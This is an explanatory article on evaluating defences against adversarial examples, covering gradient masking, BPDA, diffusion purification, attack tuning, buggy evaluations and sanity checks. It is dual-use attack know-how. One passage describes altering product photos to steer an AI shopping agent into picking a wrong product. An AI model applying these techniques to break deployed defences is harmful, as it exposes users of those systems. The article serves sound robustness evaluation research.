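| Attack | Robust accuracy of the distilled network |
|---|---|
| Original test, through the softmax | 95% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | 99% |
| Original attack, using the logits | 1% |
| Auto-PGD, loss based on logit differences | 0% |

Auto-PGD's automatic step size made no difference when its loss had no usable gradient. With a loss based on logits, the same algorithm found an adversarial example for every image.

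### Long computations

Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of successive steps. Over 100 steps, scaling the gradient by 0.9 at each step shrinks it to about 0.00003 of its original size, while scaling it by 1.1 makes it nearly 14,000 times as large. Some defences process an image in many steps like these before classifying it.

PixelDefend uses a generative model to replace each image with a more probable one nearby. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and dismissed attacks that backpropagate through the whole process as impractical. Athalye and colleagues treated the replacement step as the identity function on the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 9%.

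They also describe a way to avoid the long computation. If the attacker has a differentiable function h that produces only images the defence g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z, the attacker can search over z using the gradient of the classifier at h(z), without going through g.

Athalye and colleagues attacked Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the closest one that a generative network can produce. They found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs. A perfect search would return these examples unchanged, but Defense-GAN's search is imprecise and altered them enough to make the attack fail. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on only 45% of images. Some of Defense-GAN's remaining robustness therefore comes from its imprecise search.

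A shorter computation can also serve as the stand-in. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) attacked a defence that compresses each ImageNet photograph as a JPEG 50 times. The defended model's accuracy was 69.92% without an attack. At a budget of 8/255, an attack using gradients through all 50 rounds lowered it only to 67.92%, while an attack using gradients through a single round lowered it to 7.10%. The stand-in probably works because compressing an already compressed image changes it very little.

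### The defences of 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, and tested all nine defences that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. The researchers' new attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partly.

| Defence | Images | Cause of masking | Accuracy under the new attacks |
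|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | No useful derivative | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | No useful derivative, randomness | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | No useful derivative | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Randomness | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Randomness | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Long computation | 9% |
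| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Long computation | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None found | 15% |

The accuracies can't be used to rank the defenses, because the datasets and perturbation budgets differ. Cascade adversarial training, for example, was tested with a budget of only 0.015, but the accuracy originally claimed for it was little higher than the 15% in the table.

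Local intrinsic dimensionality is a measure for detecting adversarial examples and was not proposed as a complete defence. It missed adversarial examples that the model misclassified with high confidence, even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector.

Athalye and colleagues also object to calling a model more robust because attacking it takes more computation. If finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds on one model and one second on another, the first model is no more robust.

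### Purification with diffusion models

The main successors to PixelDefend and Defense-GAN are purification defences built on diffusion models, which are generative networks trained to remove noise. These defences add enough random noise to the input to mask a small adversarial change, then remove the noise in many small steps and classify the result.

This combines randomness with a long computation. It also creates a memory problem, because ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every step. *DiffAttack* (2023) gives all three as reasons AutoAttack fails against these defences.

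Evaluators therefore used approximate gradients, some from BPDA. DiffPure, a diffusion defence, used the adjoint method, which estimates the gradient by solving another equation backwards through the diffusion process. The surrogate method computes gradients through a version of that process with fewer, longer steps. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned whether the adjoint method gives the best gradients, since it depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. *ADBM* (2024) objected that the surrogate method doesn't compute the full gradient either.

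Checkpointing gives the exact gradient with much less memory. On the forward pass, the program saves only the image and the random noise at each step. On the backward pass, it recomputes one step at a time, finds that step's derivative and multiplies it into the gradient. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) combined checkpointing with averaging.

Du, Hill and Cai (May 2026) compared exact gradients with BPDA in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. They attacked 510 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255, using 100 steps of PGD and averaging 20 gradients at each step. They then scored every altered image by averaging the classifier's outputs over 50 new purification runs.

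| Purifier | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy, BPDA | Robust accuracy, exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous diffusion (DiffPure) | 93.33% | 86.08% | 41.76% |
| Discrete diffusion | 90.79% | 76.47% | 35.48% |
| Energy-based model | 84.51% | 49.80% | 6.08% |

An energy-based model gives unlikely images a high "energy", and this purifier lowers the energy in 1,500 small random steps.

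The adjoint method was weaker still against DiffPure, leaving 91.67% accuracy on a sample of 100 images. It was also slower, taking 23 minutes per image against 18 for exact gradients. The surrogate method took about four minutes and left 50.59% accuracy, so it is a reasonable first test but not a substitute for the exact gradient. *ADBM* had earlier reported 42.16% for DiffPure, close to Du and colleagues' 41.76%.

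These results suggest that diffusion purification provides some robustness, though far less than earlier tests indicated. The accuracies measured with exact gradients are still upper bounds on robust accuracy, and they are well below the 75.28% that the best model on RobustBench achieves under AutoAttack at the same perturbation budget.

Du and colleagues also found a reported robust accuracy that was too low. *DiffAttack* had reported 46.88% for DiffPure. When they ran its attack and scored the results with 50 new purification runs per image, they got 61.57%. They warn against attack code that treats a random defence's first error on an image as final.

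### When the exact gradient is not enough

The energy-based result comes from a model that Du and colleagues retrained with smooth activation functions (the functions applied to each unit's output). On the original model, robust accuracy was 53.5%, about the same as under BPDA.

The reason is visible in the purifier's formula. For an image x with energy U(x), one step is

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (η²/2) · ∇U(xₖ) + η · noise

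The derivative of this step is 1 minus a multiple of U's second derivative. The original model uses an activation function made of two straight lines, so U's second derivative is zero almost everywhere and the derivative of each step is exactly 1. BPDA with the identity function also gives a derivative of 1. The exact gradient is uninformative here, like the zero gradient of rounding.

Du and colleagues didn't test whether adversarial examples made on the smooth model would fool the original one. The 53.5% is therefore weak evidence of robustness, but the 6.08% can't replace it because it was measured on a different network.

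### Current practice

Papers on new purifiers still differ in how they compute gradients. *NADD* (2026) uses the surrogate method. *PurSAMERE* (2026) uses BPDA and takes up to 200 steps to compensate for the approximate gradient. Du and colleagues' BPDA attack took 100 steps and still left DiffPure at 86%, so extra steps may not help if the direction is poor. Attacks with exact gradients might give much lower figures for these two new defences, although this evidence doesn't show that either is weak. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses exact gradients and takes 200 steps, averaging 20 gradients at each step.

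Purifiers can also protect AI agents that act on what they see. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026), Lin, Guo and colleagues tested an agent that chooses one of five products on a web-shop page. The attacker visibly alters the photograph of a wrong product, by up to 64 levels out of 255, to make the agent pick it.

| Defence | Robust accuracy, attacker unaware of the defence | Robust accuracy, attack through the defence |
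|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Diffusion purifier | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Diffusion purifier with more noise | 89.2% | 80.8% |

With only 60 pages, the 57.5% has a 95% confidence interval of 45% to 70%. Lin and colleagues also averaged only two gradients per step, while Du and colleagues averaged 20, so a more thorough attack might lower the diffusion figures further. The extra noise lowered the agent's accuracy on unaltered pages by 5.3 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for the standard purifier.

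### Does realistic compression resist attack?

Compression networks can act as purifiers too. They encode an image in a compact form and reconstruct it, losing some detail. Räber and colleagues compared networks trained only to keep the reconstruction close to the original with networks also trained to make it look realistic, which they do by generating plausible texture.

The table shows accuracy on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255. HiFiC is related to Hyperprior but produces more realistic images, and CRDR has adjustable realism. The last column uses BPDA with a small network trained to imitate the compression.

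| Compression network | No attack | True gradients, 10 steps | Trained stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 78.84% | 0.98% |
| HiFiC | 61.53% | 11.83% | 24.04% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 16.30% | 28.96% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 35.88% | 47.62% |

Hyperprior is a clear case of gradient masking. Replacing its gradients with random numbers barely changed the attack's effect, while an attack using the trained stand-in broke the network almost completely. For the other three networks, the true gradients were more effective than the stand-in.

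With 400 steps, CRDR's accuracy fell to 19.22% at high realism and 7.68% at low realism. The high-realism version was more accurate without an attack, which explains part of this difference, but it also kept a larger share of that accuracy (31% compared with 17%).

Räber and colleagues argue that realism itself makes these defences hard to attack, because realistic reconstructions resemble the images the classifier learned from and the invented texture helps hide the adversarial change. They argue that gradient masking doesn't explain the advantage, because the loss surface was about equally rough at both levels of realism and a perturbation budget of 16/255 reduced accuracy to almost zero.

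The evidence doesn't rule out masking, however. By Räber and colleagues' measure, the loss varied about six times as much with either version of CRDR as without compression. At 16/255, attacking the realistic version through the trained stand-in worked better than taking ten steps with the true gradients. Räber and colleagues acknowledge that some masking remains, but they didn't try averaging gradients over nearby inputs, which had worked on other rough loss surfaces.

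The protection is modest, whatever its cause. At 8/255, the 400-step attack left the realistic version with 6.46% accuracy. Räber and colleagues also added CRDR to eleven leading ImageNet models from RobustBench. Without compression, these models kept between 58% and 71% accuracy under PGD at 4/255. Adding compression lowered each model's accuracy by about four to six percentage points.

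## How much do the attacker's settings change the measured robustness?

On a model with usable gradients, changing the attack's settings may lower robust accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, or from about 50% to zero. The settings that matter most are the number of steps, the step size, the number of random restarts, the loss, and whether the attack follows the raw gradient or only its sign.

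### Number of steps

Ensemble diversity, a defence from 2019, averages the answers of several small networks. The networks are trained to rank the wrong classes differently, so a change that fools one is less likely to fool the others. This design does not make the gradients useless. Pintor and colleagues tested it on 100 CIFAR-10 images with a maximum-norm budget of 0.031. Robust accuracy was 48% under PGD with the original test's ten steps and 0% with 100 steps.

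Ten steps were too few to cross the allowed region. Each step moved a pixel by 0.003, so ten steps moved it by at most 0.03. A pixel whose random start lay 0.02 below its original value would need 17 steps to reach the upper limit.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked the same defence with a smaller budget of 0.01. Its developers had reported 48.4% at that budget. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues strengthened the attack one change at a time, keeping the earlier changes.

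| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ten steps, each a tenth of the budget | 48% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A second kind of attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several runs of the second attack | 0% |

Running the attack for more than 250 steps did not reduce the measured robustness further, so the last reductions required new starting points and a second attack method. The second method starts from a misclassified image far outside the perturbation budget and moves along the decision boundary towards the original image.

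In the original results, the basic iterative method tended to do better than PGD, although the two differ only in where they start. With ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, a pixel can just reach the edge of the allowed region from its original value, but it often can't from a random start. Odd results like this made Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the attacks had not converged, meaning that more steps would have improved them.

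Extra attack steps make almost no difference to the measured robustness of some adversarially trained models. In *MemLoss*, Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 network partly on adversarial examples saved from the previous epoch. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy fell from 52.23% after 40 steps of PGD to 52.10% after 1,000.

An attack generally needs more steps if the perturbation budget is larger or the steps are smaller. Carlini and colleagues point out that few realistic attackers could compute 100 steps but not 1,000. A defence that works only against a 100-step attack therefore offers little protection.

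### Step size

For ensemble diversity, tripling the step size nearly halved robust accuracy without any extra gradient computations. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (Jiang, 2026) reports a similar effect in a published attack on a robot control policy, a network that turns camera images into movements. The attacker adds a visible patch to the scene to make a simulated robot arm fail at tasks such as putting a can into a bin. Without the patch, the arm succeeded 98.5% of the time.

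The defence in the table trains the image-processing part of the network to react less to the patch. The last column gives the share of the lost success that the defence recovered. In the second row, the patch lowered the undefended arm's success rate by 80 percentage points, and the defence recovered 35.5 of them, or 44%.

| Patch | Step size | Success without the defence | Success with the defence | Loss recovered |
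|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released, raw gradient | – | 17.5% | 53.5% | 44% |
| Signed gradient | 0.0001 | 18.5% | 54.0% | 44% |
| Signed gradient | 0.0005 | 3.0% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Signed gradient | 0.0015 | 3.0% | 10.0% | 7% |
| Signed gradient | 0.005 | 2.5% | 9.5% | 7% |

The paper that introduced the attack specified a step size of 0.0001. Increasing it to 0.0005 strengthens the attack without requiring more training passes, and going beyond that adds little. Someone who tested only with the published patch would conclude that the defence prevents almost half the damage.

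The step size made the difference in this comparison, and gradient masking does not explain the result. Jiang found that after defensive training, the gradients pointed in broadly similar directions but had shrunk to between a tenth and a fifth of their former size. Jiang argues that the defence fails because an attack that uses only signs ignores this shrinkage. That can't be the whole explanation, since the signed attack with the smallest step left the defence's benefit at 44%.

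Jiang also varied the number of steps in a different attack, which alters some of the camera images directly. The arm's success rate was 78% with 50 steps, 56% with 200 and 64% with 500. The increase from 200 to 500 steps is probably noise, because repeating one 50-episode test with the same random seeds changed its result by eight points. Small tests can detect large effects of a setting but can't reliably rank similarly effective settings.

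### Random restarts

For the network that Mahdi and colleagues trained, one run of PGD with 40 steps left a robust accuracy of 52.23%. Five restarts lowered it to 51.94%, ten to 51.86% and twenty to 51.82%. Most of this small drop came from the first five restarts.

Restarts help more when different starting points lead to different peaks of the loss. Tramèr and colleagues say that repeating an attack on each image can raise its success rate by ten percentage points or more. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work that found it effective to use at least ten starting points.

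Restarting an attack doesn't help when every run has the same fault. ME-Net, another defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined, randomly discards pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its developers used many restarts, but each run followed gradients that didn't properly account for this randomness. Averaging several gradients at each step addresses that problem directly.

### Choice of loss

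Three losses are common in attacks on classifiers. For an input with correct label y and logits z₁, …, z_C, they are:

cross-entropy: −z_y + log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C))

logit margin: max_{i ≠ y} zᵢ − z_y

logit ratio: (max_{i ≠ y} zᵢ − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. The attacker tries to increase the chosen loss. The logit margin and logit ratio are positive exactly when the model misclassifies the input, whereas a high cross-entropy loss does not always mean an error.

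Scaling all the logits up or down together doesn't change the predicted label, but it affects the losses differently. The table shows this for a picture of a cat.

| Logits for cat, dog and truck | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | Logit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.41 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 200, 100, 0 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | −100 | −0.5 |
| 0.02, 0.01, 0 | 1.09 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

**Cross-entropy** stalls when the model is almost certain of the correct class, as in defensive distillation. The gradient of this loss is

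(p_y − 1) · ∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i ≠ y} pᵢ · ∇ₓzᵢ

All the terms in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss nearly vanish when p_y, the probability the model assigns to the correct class, is close to 1. Croce and Hein found this effect on a CIFAR-10 model that classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. Its robust accuracy was 79.67% under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but 41.16% with a version of the logit-ratio loss. Another model's robust accuracy was 89.48% with the cross-entropy loss and 0.00% with the logit-ratio loss.

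The logit margin avoids this problem because its slope does not depend on the model's confidence. The slope does depend on the scale of the logits, so the computed gradient could in principle still be zero for a model with extremely small logits. Croce and Hein compared the margin with the logit ratio on 43 defended models. On individual models, the measured robust accuracy was up to 21 percentage points higher with the margin than with the ratio, and never more than 5 points lower.

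The logit ratio stays the same if all the logits are multiplied by a positive constant, but it needs at least three classes. An attack that uses it can stall when the logits are nearly equal, because the ratio then divides one tiny difference by another. Pintor and colleagues found this problem with deep neural rejection, a defence that gives similar, low scores to inputs unlike its training data. The problem explains why Auto-PGD was weaker against that defence with the logit ratio than with cross-entropy.

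No single loss is best on every model. Averaged over Croce and Hein's 43 models, robust accuracy under Auto-PGD was 54.00% with the cross-entropy loss, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with the ratio loss. Switching from cross-entropy to either of the other losses lowered the average by about five percentage points, while replacing the best fixed step size with Auto-PGD's automatic one lowered it by only one or two.

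Changing the loss can also strengthen an attack when extra steps and restarts don't. On another network trained by Mahdi and colleagues' method, PGD with five restarts left 52.97% robust accuracy, while PGD with the logit-margin loss and the same number of steps left 50.89%. If robust accuracy barely changes with more steps, that attack has levelled off, but a different one may still find more errors.

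Targeting each wrong class in turn can change the measured robustness as much as the choice of loss function does. Croce and Hein compared an untargeted logit-ratio attack with five restarts to a targeted version that tried nine wrong classes. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version gave lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 comparisons. The largest drop was from 48.41% to 35.93%.

Some defences require an attack loss designed for them. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues attacked assigns each class a fixed point and chooses the class whose point is closest to the network's internal features. Its developers tested it with attacks on the cross-entropy loss, using the negative distances as logits. This loss was hard to optimise because the highest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200. Dividing the logits by a constant lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from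 24% to 18%. Using a loss that moves the features directly towards a wrong class's point lowered it to under 0.5%.

### Raw or signed gradients

An attack that adds a multiple of the raw gradient changes the image very little when the gradient is small. Suppose every gradient entry is 0.0001 and the step size is 0.01. Fifty raw steps move each pixel by a total of 0.00005, while signed steps reach a budget of 0.031 in four steps. Rescaling the gradient to a fixed length also solves this problem.

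Raw gradients also weakened the original tests of deep neural rejection and of Yu and colleagues' detector. Pintor and colleagues changed other settings when they fixed those attacks, so their results don't isolate the effect of using the gradient's sign.

Jiang's comparison is cleaner because the released patch and the first signed patch had nearly the same effect. The undefended arm succeeded 17.5% of the time against one and 18.5% against the other, a difference that chance could easily explain. Using the gradient's sign therefore matters when raw gradients make the steps too short, but may make no difference otherwise.

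### Thirteen defences tested again

An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence, taking all its parts into account. Hardly any defence papers tested one in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences to find out whether this change had made results more reliable. They substantially lowered the robustness of all thirteen using only known techniques. Most of the original papers had included an adaptive attack, although three reported none. A common mistake was to reuse, unchanged, an attack that had broken an earlier defence.

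One defence, based on error-correcting codes, trains several networks to answer different yes-or-no questions about the image, then picks the class whose expected answers best match theirs. Its implementation took logarithms and exponentials of the same numbers several times, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary operations and used a logit-margin loss, which lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the reported 57% to under 20%. They then lowered it to under 5% by targeting each wrong class, using five random starts, and counting an attack as successful if it fooled the model at any step.

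Mixup inference blends each input with other images chosen at random and averages the model's logits over the blends. Its developers tested the defence by running PGD several times and averaging the resulting changes. This is a poor way to combine attacks because if one run raises a pixel by eight levels and another lowers it by eight, the average leaves the pixel unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged over the blends at every step, which lowered robust accuracy from about 57% to 43.9%, only slightly above the same network's 42.5% without the defence.

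The third case is a detector for altered speech recordings. It transcribes part of a recording separately and checks whether the result matches the beginning of the full transcript. The developers tried three adaptive attacks. One was almost exactly what Tramèr and colleagues would have chosen, but that attack did not always succeed, even with unlimited changes to the recording. Tramèr and colleagues wrote their own version, which made both transcripts match a chosen phrase, and it succeeded every time. Its median maximum-norm change was 46 on a scale of 65,536 values, compared with 41 for the undefended system. Tramèr and colleagues could not identify the original mistake because the developers had not released their attack code.

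Later defences have often had the same problem. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them. According to the paper, adversarial training is still robust in practice but scales poorly to larger models. Re-tests in 2025 also found that many language-model defences were much weaker than their original evaluations had suggested.

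### Errors in code

A programming error can make a test as misleading as a bad setting can. Sabre, a defence that filters each input before classifying it, appeared at a leading security conference in 2024. Its developers claimed that attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeeded only 11% of the time. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) broke the defence by changing one line of the released code. The developers then released three more versions, and Carlini broke each with one small change.

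| Version | What went wrong in the attack | Carlini's change | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A crude stand-in replaced a usable gradient | Remove the stand-in | 0% |
| Second | The slope of a rounding function pointed the wrong way | Add a stand-in for the rounding | 0% |
| Third | Rounding made the gradient zero | Skip the rounding during the search, but not in scoring | 0% |
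| Fourth | PGD's steps raised accuracy, for an unknown reason | Step in the opposite direction | 4% |

The first fault came from BPDA, which uses a stand-in for part of the defence when computing gradients. BPDA is a standard repair when testing some defences, but Sabre's filter already had a useful derivative and didn't need a stand-in. Without BPDA, and with 100 steps instead of seven, the attack also reduced robust accuracy on handwritten digits to 0%.

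The second result on CIFAR-10 comes from a copy that Carlini trained with the developers' code, because they had not supplied a trained model. The third version used the developers' own model and appeared to have 90% robust accuracy until Carlini changed the attack.

Jiang found in 2026 that the released robot patch used raw gradients although its paper specified signed ones, but this discrepancy made no measurable difference. Errors can also make a defence look weaker than it is, as Du and colleagues found in an earlier test of the purifier DiffPure.

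### Why weak attacks persist

The easiest way to test a new defence is to run existing attacks with their default settings. Carlini and colleagues object that the default settings were chosen for earlier models and may work badly on a new one. Adding more attacks doesn't help much if they are nearly identical. The evaluation of ensemble diversity, for example, used the basic iterative method, PGD and a momentum attack, all with ten steps.

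Developers also tend to adjust the defence but not the attack. Suppose a fixed attack fails for some technical reason on one in ten versions of a defence. A developer who tries 20 versions has an 88% chance of producing at least one that the attack fails on, and that version will probably get the highest score. Athalye and colleagues therefore liken the final adaptive attack to test data, which a developer should not use while still changing the model. If the defence changes after the test, it needs a newly adapted attack.

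An attack that fails because of a mistake looks the same as one that fails because the defence works. Developers who have spent months on a defence have little reason to prefer the first explanation. Carlini and colleagues urge them to switch at this point to trying as hard as possible to break their own work. Carlini argues that a claim of near-perfect robustness attracts reviewers more than a small improvement does, so conferences may reward developers who test their defences less thoroughly.

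Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing new defences, only one re-tested earlier ones. These outside checks also take a lot of work. When Athalye and colleagues re-tested the defences of 2018, they spent five times as long re-implementing them as attacking them. Tramèr and colleagues add that papers on broken defences usually describe only the final attack, which gives others little help in finding their own attacks.

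Incentives can't fully explain poorly tuned attacks, because tuning is difficult even for people who want the attack to succeed. The researchers who published the robot patch wanted a strong attack, but they used a step size that was far too small.

### The case for limits on tuning

Unlimited tuning makes defences harder to compare. If experts spend a month attacking one defence and an afternoon attacking another, the difference between the two figures partly reflects the difference in effort. Computation can also limit tuning, as it did when Tramèr and colleagues stopped at 43.9% for mixup inference, although they expected further runs to lower the figure.

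Croce and Hein argue that every new defence should at least be tested against a standard set of attacks that needs no tuning. This set can be nearly as strong as a search that needs much more computation. One defence's developers reported 52.81% robust accuracy using 180 restarts of 200 steps each, and the standard set gave 52.84%.

Equal settings don't guarantee a fair comparison. Sabre's developers trained their baseline on PGD examples made with seven steps instead of the usual 40, and defended this choice as matching the settings of their other tests. The baseline scored about 30% on handwritten digits at a budget of 0.3, where the usual version scores about 90%. This made Sabre's improvement look much larger than it would have against the usual version.

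A fixed attack is reasonable for ranking similar defences if its success rate has levelled off on all of them. It gives weaker support for a claim that a model is robust, because a real attacker can keep adjusting the settings. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied, and concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks.

The strongest attack may also be useless for ranking defences. Jiang tested a second robot policy that combined its overlapping predictions by taking either their mean or their median. The arm never succeeded with either method under a 200-step attack, but under a 20-step attack it succeeded 1.0% of the time with the mean and 59.5% with the median.

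## How can a weak attack be recognised?

A weak attack often produces results that can't be right, such as a lower success rate with a larger perturbation budget. Evaluators can catch many weak attacks by looking for such contradictions, and others by examining the search's progress or comparing the results with those of other attacks on the same images. None of these checks can prove that an attack is as strong as possible.

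### Results that should not occur

Carlini and colleagues recommend several sanity tests that need little more than a table of results.

An iterative attack should fool the model on at least as many images as a one-step attack, because it could take the same step and then improve on it. If it does worse, it helps to plot the loss for one image against the number of steps. The loss should mostly rise, and if it doesn't, a smaller step size may help.

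A larger budget should never lower the success rate, since it allows every change that a smaller budget allows.

A very large budget should bring accuracy down to chance or below. With a maximum-norm budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same solid grey picture. The model assigns that picture one label, so with ten equally common classes it is right at most a tenth of the time. In the Euclidean norm, the median distance from a handwritten digit to the most similar digit with a different label is less than 9, so a claim that the median digit can withstand larger changes must be wrong.

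Attacks that don't use gradients should not beat attacks that do, because an attacker with white-box access can do everything a black-box attacker can. Some gradient-free attacks estimate the slope of the loss in a direction u from two queries to the model:

slope ≈ (L(x + hu) − L(x − hu)) / 2h

If h is large enough, this can work on a defence that rounds pixel values, where backpropagation returns only zeros. Other gradient-free attacks need only the predicted label. All of these attacks are slow. According to Carlini and colleagues, black-box attacks often take over 100,000 queries, while gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 generally level off within 100 to 1,000 steps. If a gradient-free attack still does better than a gradient attack, the model is probably masking its gradients. Gradient-free attacks also tend to fail on randomised models, so their failure there is not good evidence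 of robustness.

The table shows invented robust accuracies at four maximum-norm budgets for a model that classifies 90% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly.

| Attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 71% | 58% | 52% | 47% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 66% | 62% | 41% | 35% |
| Gradient-free attack | 74% | 66% | 59% | 50% |

The results fail two of the four tests. At 8/255, PGD succeeds on fewer images than a single-step attack does. At 128/255, just over half the pixel range, the best attack still leaves 35% accuracy, but the true figure can't be above about 10% because every image can be turned into the same grey picture. The results pass the other two tests, because accuracy falls along every row and the gradient-free attack never beats PGD.

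Averages can also hide PGD's failure on images that a gradient-free attack breaks. At 8/255, PGD breaks 28 of every 100 images and the gradient-free attack breaks 24. If PGD misses 10 of those 24, the two attacks together break 38, and robust accuracy is at most 52%. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise comparing attacks image by image and looking for what the images broken only by the gradient-free attack have in common.

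They also suggest testing the attack on easier targets. An evaluator can remove the parts of the defence meant to provide robustness, or fix a randomised defence to one random choice. If the attack still fails, the attack itself is probably faulty. Likewise, anyone who writes a new attack should first try it on a model known to be vulnerable.

Carlini and colleagues warn against judging a defence by whether it satisfies their full checklist. They expect that some useless defences would satisfy every item, and they note that some of the strongest defences of the time did not.

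### Six indicators of failure

Pintor and colleagues propose six indicators of a weak attack, which a program can compute automatically. Most of them describe the attack's search, whereas sanity tests compare final results.

| Indicator | When it flags an input | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or computing it causes an error | Replace the faulty part with a differentiable stand-in (BPDA) |
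| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more very close to the input | Average gradients over random choices or nearby points |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a failure | Return the best point found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for 1% or more of the total improvement | Take more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The result fools the model on which the attack ran but not the defended model | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
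| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

The second indicator draws s = 100 random points x₁, …, x_s within a Euclidean distance of 0.001 of the input x and computes

V(x) = min( (1/s) · Σᵢ |L(x) − L(xᵢ)| / |L(x)|, 1 )

For a CIFAR-10 image, that distance is about 0.005 of a pixel level per value, which should hardly affect a smooth model. If the loss is 0.50 at the image and differs by an average of 0.08 at the nearby points, V is 16% and the indicator flags the input.

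The fourth indicator tracks the best loss found so far. Suppose it rises from 0.4 to 2.4 over 50 steps, with 0.1 of that rise in the last ten. Those ten steps account for 5% of the improvement, so the attack should have run for longer. The sixth indicator is needed because this one can't detect an attack that got stuck and stopped improving early.

Pintor and colleagues start by computing the first two indicators on a small random sample (ten inputs in their experiments) and fixing any problems, because an attack with useless gradients isn't worth running on a whole test set. They then run the attack on all the inputs, check the next three indicators, and repeat the attack where one of them flags a problem. If the attack still fails but no indicator flags a problem, they run the unlimited attack on a small sample. For the first two indicators and the last, one flagged input is enough to report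 a failure.

The last two repairs require someone to understand the defence, and Pintor and colleagues could not automate them.

At least one indicator flagged a problem in the original tests of each of seven earlier defences. For ensemble diversity and deep neural rejection, the attack was still improving on every input when it ended. The indicators flagged no problems in two sound evaluations, one of an undefended network and one of an adversarially trained network. These results are good evidence that the indicators detect known mistakes. They give little evidence of how often the indicators miss unfamiliar problems, because most of the seven defences were chosen because others had already found their evaluations wrong. Two sound evaluations are also too few to estimate how often the indicators raise false alarms.

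Pintor and colleagues also ran two versions of Auto-PGD on five models from the RobustBench leaderboard. Only the sixth indicator flagged a problem. Even with no limit on the size of the change, the attacks failed on two to five of the ten inputs tested for each model. Pintor and colleagues call these evaluations unreliable. The flag doesn't measure how far off the robust accuracy at 8/255 was, though, because an attack may get stuck far from the original image and still search well close to it.

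A stronger attack may still exist even if no indicator flags a problem. Pintor and colleagues compare this to software testing, which can remove known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none.

### A defence that passed the checklist

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of masked gradients in 2018. Four correspond to the sanity tests above, and the fifth is that random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. They warned that the list might not cover every case, but researchers proposing new defences began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence did not rely on masking.

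*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample. Parametric noise injection adds random noise inside a network and learns the strength of that noise during training. Its developers had reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes, then attacked them at 4/255.

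| Network | Unaltered images | Fast gradient sign method | PGD | PGD, averaging 25 gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 78.12% | 61.72% | 50.94% | – |
| With noise in the weights | 82.02% | 71.24% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise seems to add almost ten points of robust accuracy, but with averaged gradients the noisy network does about six points worse than the one without it. The same reversal occurred in all 16 noisy networks tested, across two architectures, two budgets and several ways of adding the noise.

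The table also shows why the first sanity test missed the problem. The noise weakened the one-step attack and PGD by similar amounts, so PGD still outperformed the one-step attack. Popovic and colleagues took the other four results from the defence's developers without repeating the tests. They recommend adding an attack with averaged gradients to the checklist, but concede that even this may not expose every case.

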